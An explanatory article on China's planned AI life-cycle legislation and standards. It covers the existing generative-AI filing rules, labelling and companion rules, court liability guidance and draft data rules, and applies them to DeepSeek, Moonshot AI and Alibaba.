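# How China's planned AI life-cycle rules would apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba

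## What the NDRC announced and why three companies were named

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through many separate rules rather than a single statute. Most cover one kind of use, such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic video or chatbots. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry that plans China's economy, said the government would speed up work on a single AI statute. The official also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, including development, training, release, operation and withdrawal.

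Press reports on the same day linked the plan to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, three Chinese developers whose models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. No draft accompanied the announcement, so any account of what the plan means for the three companies has to start from a few spoken sentences. Their wording seems to have changed in translation from Chinese into English and back.

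### What Wang Ruomeng said

The NDRC made the announcement at the first in a series of press conferences on the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The session dealt with new sources of economic growth. According to the NDRC's notice, reproduced in Cnfol's *国家发展改革委举行奋进“十五五”系列新闻发布会 介绍培育壮大新动能有关情况* (2026), five officials briefed more than 60 reporters on subjects ranging from the marine economy to data policy. Zhang Xiaochong's report for the Beijing News, *“十五五”期间如何培育壮大新动能，国家发展改革委划重点* (2026), covers AI last, after topics including seafood and cruise ships.

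Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's Department of Innovation and High-Tech Development, answered the AI questions. The post is about three ranks below the minister who chairs the commission. The fullest wording is in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, and it has two tracks. On the first, the government will sum up China's experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation as the framework for the whole legal system for AI. On the second, it will speed up legislation that regulates key uses and safeguards "common elements", the official term for inputs that all AI shares, such as data, computing power and algorithms. It will also set up safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life cycle of AI.

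A comprehensive AI law would set general rules for AI, regardless of who makes it or what it does. The other track consists of several pieces of legislation and a set of standards, which different bodies could finish at different times. The idea of pursuing both tracks together is older than the press conference. Geopolitechs, a website on Chinese technology policy, quoted an expert named Zhang, who took an earlier change in the official language to mean that the state wanted to coordinate a top-level AI law with "elemental and sectoral laws" on data, algorithms and applications.

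Caixin puts the life-cycle standards on the second track, beside the legislation on inputs and uses. The state news agency Xinhua shortened the statement. Its report, *国家发展改革委新闻发布会聚焦培育壮大新动能* (Wei and Zou, 2026), lists the comprehensive legislation, the life-cycle standards and supervised trial schemes together, without dividing them into tracks. If Caixin kept the structure of the original, the standards do not have to wait for the comprehensive law, and the companies could be working to them first.

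Jiang (2026) writes in the state radio report *佳话现场丨“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* that Wang also promised to build safety into the development, use and governance of AI. The harms listed were algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data, emotional dependence on chatbots, and jobs lost to automation. Wang wanted better technical means of tracing who misuses AI, and special protection for minors and old people. Wei and Zou add that government departments should coordinate more closely and recognise one another's regulatory findings. This could save the companies work, because a developer that now answers to several regulators might have to pass some checks only once.

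In Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026), Wang also said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world during the year, and that a Chinese-developed model had recently helped respond to one of them. Wang did not identify the incident or the model. Wang concluded that countries should coordinate on reporting vulnerabilities and warning of risks.

### Safeguarding data and computing power, or restraining them

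Press reports shortened the plan to a set of rules running "from data to compute", leaving out the verb, which is the source of the difficulty.

Caixin's sentence uses one verb for the inputs to AI and another for its uses. The verb for data, computing power and algorithms is 保障 (*baozhang*), which means to guarantee, safeguard or ensure and also appears in the Chinese term for social security. The verb for key uses of AI is 规范 (*guifan*), which means to regulate or bring into line. This wording suggests that the planned legislation would help developers get data and computing power at least as much as it would police them.

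The other, restrictive reading appeared within hours, in some cases in the same article as the first. Phoenix's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026), a news site's retelling of foreign coverage, opens by describing safety standards that cover the full chain of data, computing power and algorithms, but later quotes Wang as saying that legislation will *support the development* of those inputs. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated news summary, gives the restrictive reading, describing "oversight of what AI systems rely on". A reader of either article could easily conclude that Beijing meant to ration training data.

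Wang's sentence closely follows the legislative plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in May 2026. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes the plan, whose list is longer than Wang's. After data, computing power and algorithms, it adds property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security under the same verb. These additions somewhat weaken the supply reading, because safeguarding cybersecurity means putting duties on the companies that run networks rather than subsidizing them.

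Still, most of the surrounding evidence favours supply. The Five-Year Plan that the briefing was meant to explain, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, has a chapter on these three inputs, and the chapter's title calls for strengthening their "efficient supply". The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes an action plan that the NDRC issued with other departments in July 2026, which includes more high-quality data and better access to computing power. In an interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, put freeing the flow of data, algorithms and computing power first among the tasks for the next three to five years. Zhi thought the lack of rules in this area held the industry back more than any other gap.

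Angela Zhang (2024) argued that foreign commentators had paid too much attention to the restrictive side of Chinese AI rules. According to Zhang, the rules offered the public little protection and mainly served to send the industry a "strong pro-growth signal" and to coordinate the parties who had to act on it. The remark about safeguarding inputs fits this pattern well, since an official of the planning ministry made it at a briefing on growth.

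The case for restraint rests mostly on other measures Beijing was considering in 2026. Those measures would constrain data and technology, but they concern foreign access and national security. The sentence Caixin printed is about neither, so it would be a mistake to interpret it in light of them. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that the government was weighing controls on model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), training data and chip designs. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described official talks with companies about limiting what foreigners could use.

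The words therefore more naturally refer to supply, but a law that increases the supply of data can also restrict developers. If a statute let developers train on copyrighted text under certain conditions, they could use that text without fear of a lawsuit, but training outside those conditions would be plainly unlawful. Zhi's own proposal would both free the flow of data and regulate the lawful use of training data. The effect on DeepSeek or Moonshot would depend on the conditions, and Wang gave no hint of what they might be.

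### Who could turn the statement into rules

The NDRC cannot deliver most of what Wang described by itself. Five bodies matter here, and they do quite different things.

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets in full once a year, so its Standing Committee, which meets about every two months, passes most laws. The Standing Committee has amended the Cybersecurity Law to add provisions on AI, as Singh reported in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* (2025). The State Council, which ranks below the NPC, runs the government. It issues its own regulations and sends draft laws to the NPC. The Ministry of Justice does much of the preparation. In May 2026 a vice-minister of justice confirmed that comprehensive AI legislation was on the ministry's agenda, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push*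 (2026).

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates generative AI day to day. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public deals with the CAC first, because it runs the system in which companies register their services and, where the rules require it, submit a safety assessment. The CAC also writes new rules, usually with other agencies. The University of Cologne's law blog describes a set from April 2026, issued with four other agencies, that covers AI companions that simulate a human personality. The CAC can also investigate companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that the regulator was looking into DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that might have reached Anthropic.

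The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the AI industry and many of its technical standards. Its *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which it wrote with the central cyberspace office (the CAC's Communist Party name) and others, is the official guide to how China should draw up AI standards. Many of the safety standards come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

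The NDRC handles planning, funding and infrastructure. After the government launched its "AI+" campaign in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, the NDRC issued a roadmap of funding and reforms. Zhu's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* also describes the roadmap as a way to prevent "disorderly competition". In July 2026, the NDRC promised to cut waste in building computing centres and to advance AI legislation, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026).

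The NDRC can make binding rules for AI, within limits. China's Legislation Law allows ministries and commissions to issue departmental rules in their own fields. When a matter crosses several fields, they either issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. A departmental rule also needs a basis in a higher law or State Council decision before it can add to anyone's obligations. The NDRC has used this power for AI before, as one of seven bodies that signed the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, China's first rules specific to generative AI, in an effort led by the CAC. Any binding rule on generative AI that the NDRC signs would most likely take a similar form.

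The NDRC has a smaller part in making statutes. For example, eight days after the Standing Committee passed the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April 2025, an NDRC vice-chair helped explain it at a press conference alongside officials from the legislature's legal office and the Ministry of Justice (State Council Information Office, 2025). The vice-minister of justice, not the NDRC vice-chair, described how the law was drafted. The NDRC would have input into the comprehensive AI law that Wang said the government would speed up, but the NPC would vote on it.

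The rank of an instrument decides how hard it can bite, so it is worth having the order in view.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; overrides everything below it | Cybersecurity Law, with its AI provisions |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, but must not contradict a law | Network Data Security Management Regulations (2024) |
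| Departmental rule | Ministries, commissions and the CAC, often jointly | Binding, with narrow power to create penalties | Interim Measures (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding technical requirement | Standard for labelling AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended national standard | State standards authorities; TC260 drafts many on AI security | Voluntary, unless a rule or regulator relies on it | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |

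The last two rows are standards, not legislation. A mandatory standard is binding because the Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that don't meet it. A recommended standard has no such backing, but it can become compulsory in practice once a regulator uses it to decide whether to approve a service.

The upper rows differ most clearly in the penalties they allow. Where no law or administrative regulation covers a matter, the Administrative Penalty Law allows departmental rules to set only warnings, public criticism or fines. In 2021 the State Council capped such fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly US$14,000) in ordinary cases, which is too little to matter to Alibaba. Drafters get around the cap by referring to penalties in higher laws, as the Interim Measures do, but this works only where a higher law already covers the offence. Zhi told Legal Daily that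 algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessments now rest on departmental rules, and that the state should in time raise them to a higher legal rank to give them more authority.

Wang's statement leaves unclear where most of the planned rules would sit on this ladder. "Basic, comprehensive legislation" suggests the top rung, but "legislation" on inputs and uses might mean laws, regulations or departmental rules, since officials use the word loosely. "Safety standards" could be mandatory or recommended, which would affect developers very differently. "Ethical norms" have no fixed rank.

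### Where the three names came from

The Chinese reports of the briefing in Xinhua, Caixin, state radio, Sina Finance and the Beijing News do not say that Wang named DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Phoenix names them, but in its own words and not in a quotation from Wang. It says the new system would cover the Chinese companies now competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, "from DeepSeek and Moonshot to Alibaba".

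Phoenix took its story from another outlet, crediting "US media" in the headline and naming Bloomberg in the text. AiSeek also cites Bloomberg. It names the same three companies and makes the same comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic and the same claim that the framework is among the most comprehensive anywhere. The two articles are unlikely to have arrived at all of this independently, so both probably draw on a Bloomberg report from the day of the press conference.

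Phoenix's quotation of Wang supports the same conclusion. Phoenix has "core elements" where Caixin has "common elements", and "support the development of" where Caixin has "safeguard". The two also use different words for ethical norms. One would expect these differences if one person had translated Wang's words into English and another had translated them back into Chinese. If that inference is right, the Bloomberg text probably used "support", and its reporter understood the sentence as a promise of supply. The NDRC's notice ends with a heading for the full transcript of the briefing, which could settle the exact wording and show whether any speaker named a company.

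The NDRC had named two of the three companies before, but to praise them. On 31 July 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Yi, praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing open models with a trillion parameters, presenting the companies as proof that Chinese AI was doing well. He did not mention Alibaba. In the same statement, he promised faster progress on an AI law. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported the remarks.

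Other official dealings in 2026 involved different sets of companies. The July talks on overseas access included Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The Straits Times. The investigation that Stan described concerned DeepSeek and Moonshot. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reported that in October a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. No two of these lists match, though DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in both the praise and the investigation. There is no sign of an official category made up of only DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

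The three companies were probably named because a reporter writing for foreign readers needed examples of Chinese developers those readers had heard of. AiSeek also treats them as examples and warns that they are not a complete list. The rules are still likely to cover all three, because Chinese AI rules usually apply to an activity, such as offering a generative service to the public, and all three companies do the things that any life-cycle rule would have to cover. The same is true of ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Z.ai and MiniMax. It would be wrong to suppose that the NDRC has picked out three firms for special treatment.

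### The three companies

DeepSeek is an unlisted company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had co-founded. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers. DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and get answers back. It also publishes its main models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. On 3 December 2026, a month after Wang spoke, DeepSeek released an internal policy on severe AI risks, described in Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

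Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up of the same age as DeepSeek, founded by Yang Zhilin, a machine-learning researcher. Its chatbot and its family of models are both called Kimi. Like DeepSeek, it sells an API and has released large models with open weights. Outside investors own much of the company. They include Alibaba, which disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 per cent, though later funding rounds may have diluted that stake.

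Alibaba, also based in Hangzhou and listed in New York and Hong Kong, made its money in online shopping and runs one of China's largest cloud computing businesses. Phoenix reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than 600 million times and that other developers had built more than 170,000 models on them. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but kept some of the strongest closed. It offers a chatbot and an API, and rents servers to other companies that train and run their own models. Legislation on computing power would therefore affect Alibaba as a seller, and DeepSeek and Moonshot mainly as users.

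### What Wang left out

The NDRC released no text of the rules, and Wang gave no date for a draft or for entry into force. The only timeframe in Wei and Zou's account is the Five-Year Plan period, which runs to the end of 2030. According to Phoenix, Wang promised transition periods and regular reviews of the rules, but did not say how long the transitions would last or how often the reviews would take place.

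The announcement also set no threshold. Rules of this kind often apply only above a certain number of users, level of revenue or amount of computing power used to train a model, and the threshold would determine whether they bind a few large developers or thousands of small ones. Wang did not say whether publishing a model's weights would count as a release, which is the first thing DeepSeek and Moonshot would want to know. The reports name no lead regulator for the life-cycle standards and mention no penalties. There may be no penalties if the standards turn out to be recommended rather than mandatory.

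## The generative AI rules the companies already follow

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are already subject to several sets of AI rules. Since August 2023, any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to follow the Interim Measures, and the CAC has since issued rules on labelling AI-generated content and on AI companions. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, told judges how to decide lawsuits over AI. The NDRC's plan would change more for the three companies where these rules leave gaps.

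### Whom the Interim Measures cover

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The definition of a provider includes companies that offer the service through an API, so DeepSeek would still be covered if it closed its chatbot and only sold access to other developers. If a service run from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. The Measures do not define "the public", but *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, says the term is interpreted very widely.

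Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can therefore give its staff an AI assistant without filing anything, and Moonshot can train a model and use it in its own offices. A chatbot that Moonshot offered only to customers abroad would also fall outside the Measures. The CAC's April 2023 draft had no explicit exemption. *平衡与发展* (2023), an analysis by Duan, Cai and Jin for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, says the change greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development.

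Article 7 complicates the exemption because it regulates how providers train their models. A company becomes a provider only when it offers a service, and by then it has usually finished most of the training. The most workable reading is that a developer may train a model without telling anyone, but must be able to show that the training was lawful if it later launches the model in China. Under Article 19, inspectors can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how its algorithms work. A company that hopes to launch a model there therefore has good reason to keep records from the start.

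### Duties on data, content and users

Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must take effective measures to make the data more accurate and diverse. The April 2023 draft would have required them to guarantee the data's accuracy, which nobody who trains on billions of web pages could do. When people label data by hand, for example by marking which of two answers is better, the provider must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check their work.

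The content duties are broader and more political. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", and banned content includes incitement to subversion, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination, starting with algorithm design and the choice of training data. Article 9 gives them the responsibilities of a producer of online content, as if they had written the chatbot's answers. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for instance) and report it to the authorities. If users use the service to break the law, the provider must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and must also keep records and report them.

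Other duties resemble consumer protection. A provider has to sign a service agreement with registered users, disclose whom the service is for, and take measures against overreliance or addiction among minors. It may not collect personal information it does not need or unlawfully keep chat records that identify the user. It also has to offer an easy way to complain and publish how long a reply will take. Users who think a service breaks the rules can report it directly to the regulator.

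### How filing works

Article 17 adds a step for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older internet rules and refers to services people could use to spread views or organise. A chatbot that anyone can use on any subject almost certainly qualifies.

The article requires the company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. It does not mention a separate filing for the model behind the service, which has become the main hurdle before launch. Regulators developed this procedure in practice, on the basis of the article, so the text of the Measures is a poor guide to it. Bit Wise, writing under a pseudonym in the newsletter ChinaTalk, observed in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that debate about the 2023 rules had focused more on their wording than on how officials applied them.

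A company first has to assess its own service, usually against the national standard *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025). The standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets requirements for training data, the model and safety measures, and includes reference methods for assessing them. TC260's 2024 version of these requirements gives an idea of the test. The company had to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. It also had to check that the model refused at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The latter set covered subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture, so a company could not pass by making the chatbot avoid all sensitive subjects.

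How strictly companies follow the 2025 standard is uncertain. Its final text adds detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubted in a note to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its English translation of the standard, that regulators could enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers were competing so fiercely and updating their models so quickly.

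After the assessment, the company applies to the cyberspace office in its province. According to the Guangzhou government's guide for local businesses, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial office passes the application up to the national CAC. If the service passes, the CAC gives it a number and adds it to a published official list. The procedure works much like a licence, although it is called a "filing", because the company has to pass it before launching and can't merely notify the regulator.

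The Measures set no deadline for the decision and no procedure for appealing a refusal. The CAC's lists include only the services that pass, so outsiders cannot tell how many applications fail or why. A company that fails can presumably revise the model or its filters and reapply, but it cannot lawfully open the service to the public in the meantime.

The CAC is accepting services at a growing rate. It had accepted 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore accepted about 500 services in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. It accepted 133 in September and October alone, or roughly three every working day. At that rate, officials probably rely heavily on the companies' own assessments,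 though they may examine a famous chatbot much more closely than an obscure one.

Two other procedures are easy to confuse with this filing, partly because Chinese uses the same word, *beian*, for filing a model and registering an algorithm.

| Procedure | Who has to complete it | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Filing of a generative AI service | A company that offers the public a service built on its own model | Provincial cyberspace office, then the national CAC, before launch |
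| Registration of an app | A company whose public app directly calls a model that has already passed filing | Local cyberspace office |
| Algorithm registration | A company whose public service uses algorithms to recommend or generate content and could influence opinion | CAC's online system, within ten working days of starting the service |

Algorithm registration is older than filing and less demanding. It comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The company describes what its algorithm does, submits a self-assessment and provides a summary for publication. Registering an app is also simpler than filing, because the model the app uses has already passed the filing process. By the end of October 2026, 955 apps had been registered. An app or feature that has launched must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

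Where the higher laws behind the Measures set no penalty for a breach, Article 21 lets regulators warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. A suspension would probably hurt a chatbot company more than a fine. App stores can also enforce the rules. In July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to Xie and Zhao's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), another analysis for Han Kun. The store told the developers that they lacked the permits required under earlier rules on synthetic media. Shanghai's cyberspace office ran special enforcement campaigns on generative AI in late 2025, according to *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird.

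### Labels, companions and the Cybersecurity Law

The Interim Measures contained little on labelling and referred providers to the rules on synthetic media. Since 1 September 2025, a separate set of labelling measures and a mandatory national standard have provided the details. DLA Piper's guide distinguishes two kinds of label. An explicit label is one a person can notice, such as a line of text, a sound or a mark on an image. An implicit label is a technical marker in the file's data that software can detect. Providers must add one or both, depending on the content and how people can use it. They must also restrict the spread of unlabelled content on their platforms, through their terms of use or by technical means.

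The April 2026 rules on AI companions are the newest of these rules and took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares the final text with the December 2025 draft. The draft covered all "human-like" AI, while the final rules cover only services that provide continuous emotional interaction, with exceptions for everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The CAC and its partner agencies also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user is at risk of suicide. The provider must instead take necessary measures, including offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

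The agencies made the rules stricter for children. A provider may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, needs a parent's consent for users under 14, and must offer separate modes for different age groups. An ordinary assistant such as Kimi seems to fall outside these rules as long as users treat it as a tool. If Moonshot added a character that remembered the user and acted as a friend every evening, the rules would probably apply to that feature. Few companies appear to have filed such services so far, since the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 includes only one.

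The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law has a higher legal rank than any of these rules, but it gives the three companies nothing to comply with. The clause, Article 20, was added in a revision that took effect on 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China pointed out that the article appears in a chapter about what the state will do and creates no new duties for developers. The CAC or another agency could still cite it as a basis for later rules.

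The same revision had a more direct effect by raising the highest fines in the Cybersecurity Law to 10 million yuan (roughly US$1.4 million). The Interim Measures rely on that law for their penalties.

### When a provider has to pay for harm

The rules described so far cover companies' obligations to the state. The Supreme People's Court addressed their obligations to people harmed by their AI in *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a 24-article opinion published on 7 September 2026. The opinion guides judges in applying existing laws such as the Civil Code and does not create new law.

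Under Article 3, a company is liable for harm done with AI only if it was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. So someone who loses money because of a chatbot's mistake has to show more than the mistake and the loss. Judges are to consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, how serious and widespread the potential harm was, and what the developer or provider did, or could technically have done, to prevent it. *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang's commentary for Legal Daily, contrasts this with the treatment of self-driving cars and other physical products. These can injure people directly, so the court placed them under product liability, where the main question is whether the product was defective. The court treats generative AI differently because it mainly produces information.

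A case in Hangzhou shows how the fault test works. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the error and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, as Liang recounts in an article for the law firm Gowling WLG. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's lawsuit. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court found that the company had taken reasonable care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong. But the People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions another case, in which an AI invented a criminal accusation and the court held the provider liable.

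Article 7 sets a clearer test for damage to someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. The victim notifies the provider, with proof of identity and initial evidence, and the provider becomes liable if it does not promptly stop generating the content. A user who deliberately prompted the AI to produce the content is liable too. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained in CCTV News's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that a provider cannot foresee every prompt or check so much output in advance, but it can act once someone complains.

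This approach is milder than the Interim Measures, under which the CAC can treat Moonshot as the producer of everything Kimi writes. If a private person sues over a false statement, Article 7 treats the company more like a website that hosts other people's posts.

In copyright cases the developer has more to prove. A rights holder must first show that the AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the original work. Li Jian, the chief judge of the court's intellectual property division, said in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) that a developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Outsiders could not obtain this evidence themselves. The court did not decide whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful, because opinions differed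 too much during drafting.

### Taking Kimi from training to launch

Suppose Moonshot starts building a new model for its Kimi chatbot by collecting web pages, books and other text. Since it has not yet offered the model to anyone, the exemption in Article 2 arguably applies, but copyright and privacy law apply regardless. Under Article 6 of the court's opinion, Moonshot can generally train on personal information that people have lawfully made public, within reasonable limits and unless they have clearly refused. If the use would seriously affect someone's rights, Moonshot needs that person's consent. Its position on copyrighted books is less secure because the court left that question open. Moonshot also has to record its sources at this stage, since a judge or inspector may ask for them after launch.

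Moonshot then hires people to write and compare answers, and uses their work to train the model further. The duties to set labelling rules, train the workers and spot-check their labels apply here, at least once the company intends to offer the model to the public. Next, its employees test the model. The Interim Measures do not require Moonshot to tell the CAC that the model exists or to report the test results, although separate rules on ethics review may require a company committee to examine the project.

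The regulator gets involved when Moonshot wants to offer the model to users in China. Moonshot assesses the training data, the model and the safeguards, and sends the results to the Beijing cyberspace office, which passes them to the national CAC. If Kimi already has a filing, Moonshot may only have to change it, since Article 17 also covers modifications. It is unclear how large an update has to be before this duty applies. The CAC recorded one changed filing in September and October 2026, which seems low for an industry that updates its models every few months. Either companies file major new versions as new services, or most updates go ahead without a recorded change.

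By launch day Moonshot must display the model's name and filing number, publish its service agreement, open a complaints channel and have its labels working. The rules on synthetic media also require it to verify users' identities, usually through a phone number. If the launch involves a new algorithm, the company has ten working days to register it. After launch, Moonshot has ongoing duties to remove illegal output, correct the model, protect users' chat records and respond to people who complain that Kimi has defamed them.

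DeepSeek would go through the same stages for its own chatbot. Other companies also run its published models, and a company that offers one to the Chinese public takes on the duties of a provider for that service. Alibaba would file its own Qwen services in the same way. If its cloud business sells access to another developer's model through Alibaba's own API, Alibaba may well count as the provider of that service too. If it rents servers to a customer that runs the model itself, most of these duties would fall on the customer.

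In the Kimi example, no official has to see the model until Moonshot wants to launch it, and the assessment then concentrates on its training data and its answers. Suppose internal tests showed that the new model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Moonshot could let employees use it for months without launching it, and the Interim Measures would not require the company to tell the CAC, restrict access or protect the model from theft. If Moonshot did launch it, the filing might well catch a chatbot that gave out hacking instructions, because those are harmful content. Measuring how much damage a skilled attacker could do with the model would take a different kind of test.

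The court's opinion fills a little of this gap. Judges deciding whether a company was at fault can consider the potential risks and the precautions that were technically possible, so a developer that ignored an alarming test result might lose a lawsuit. But that can happen only after someone has been harmed, traced the harm to the model and sued.

Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek described the rules in much the same way in a co-written article in *Science*, which the earlier issue of AI Safety in China summarises. Their co-authors included the lead drafters of two scholarly proposals for an AI law. The group wrote that Chinese regulation focuses on those who provide AI services and exempts scientific research and the open release of models. They considered this good for innovation but suggested "a more cautious approach" for the most advanced models, because criminals or terrorists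 could misuse a powerful open model with extreme consequences.

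## Rules for data, computing power and algorithms

Chinese law treats data, computing power and algorithms, the three inputs Wang promised to safeguard, very differently. Security and privacy laws already cover data, and draft data rules written for AI have existed since 26 November 2026. The state has dealt with computing power mainly by planning it and getting companies to pay for it. It has a registration system for algorithms, but registration does little to protect or test a developer's methods.

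### Who may hold, trade and train on data

China has detailed rules on keeping data safe but no general rule on who owns it. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both passed in 2021, restrict what companies may do with sensitive or personal data, and the Civil Code leaves the protection of data to other laws. If a factory wants to sell Alibaba ten years of readings from its machines, it has no statute that makes the readings its property, and Alibaba cannot be sure that the maker of the machines won't claim them too.

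The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 under the NDRC, is mainly responsible for filling this gap. It treats data as an economic resource and works on property rights, trading and public datasets, while the CAC remains responsible for privacy and much of data security. The NDRC therefore has more direct control over data policy than over the rules for chatbots. In June 2026 the data administration released a plan that MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) called the first national blueprint for developing data for AI. The plan included putting rules on data rights into practice.

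The National Data Administration published its draft *关于完善数据规则 赋能人工智能创新发展的若干意见* (2026) 23 days after Wang spoke, and the public had until 6 December to comment. Its twelve measures build on a December 2022 scheme in which the Party leadership and the State Council avoided the question of who owns data by setting out separate rights to hold, use and trade it. Under the draft, a company with the right to use a dataset could train and run AI models on it, and a company with the right to trade it could supply it to others for the same purposes. A company could acquire these rights by collecting data, deriving new data from existing data, buying it or taking a licence. It would still have to obey the law, keep to its contracts and respect other people's rights.

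The Supreme People's Court had listed the same four routes in its September opinion, when it told judges to protect developers' rights in lawfully acquired data. People's Daily Online illustrated the clause in *“说法”特别策划——为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026) with a company that spent almost three years recording speech, then found part of its dataset on another firm's website, where registered users could download it for free. A developer in that position could now rely on the court's opinion and, if the draft is adopted, on the data administration's scheme.

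Several of the draft's detailed provisions would change how the three companies buy and handle data:

- If a contract does not mention what the buyer may use the data for, the buyer could train AI on it. Sellers who object would have to write a restriction into the contract.
- A business that uses a cloud service could copy the data its use generates and give the copy to another company for training. The cloud provider could train on that data only with the customer's explicit permission.
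- A contractor that processes data for someone else would get no rights in the raw data, the intermediate data or the results, unless a law or the contract provided otherwise.
- A buyer could use a certificate from a data registry as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, which might reduce or remove its liability if the data turned out to be tainted.

The second and third provisions matter most to Alibaba, because its cloud business holds a lot of other companies' data. They would stop Alibaba from using that data freely to train Qwen, and would let its customers move some of it to Moonshot or DeepSeek. The condition about contracts could cause trouble for any developer that trains on the output of a rival's model if the rival's terms of service forbid it.

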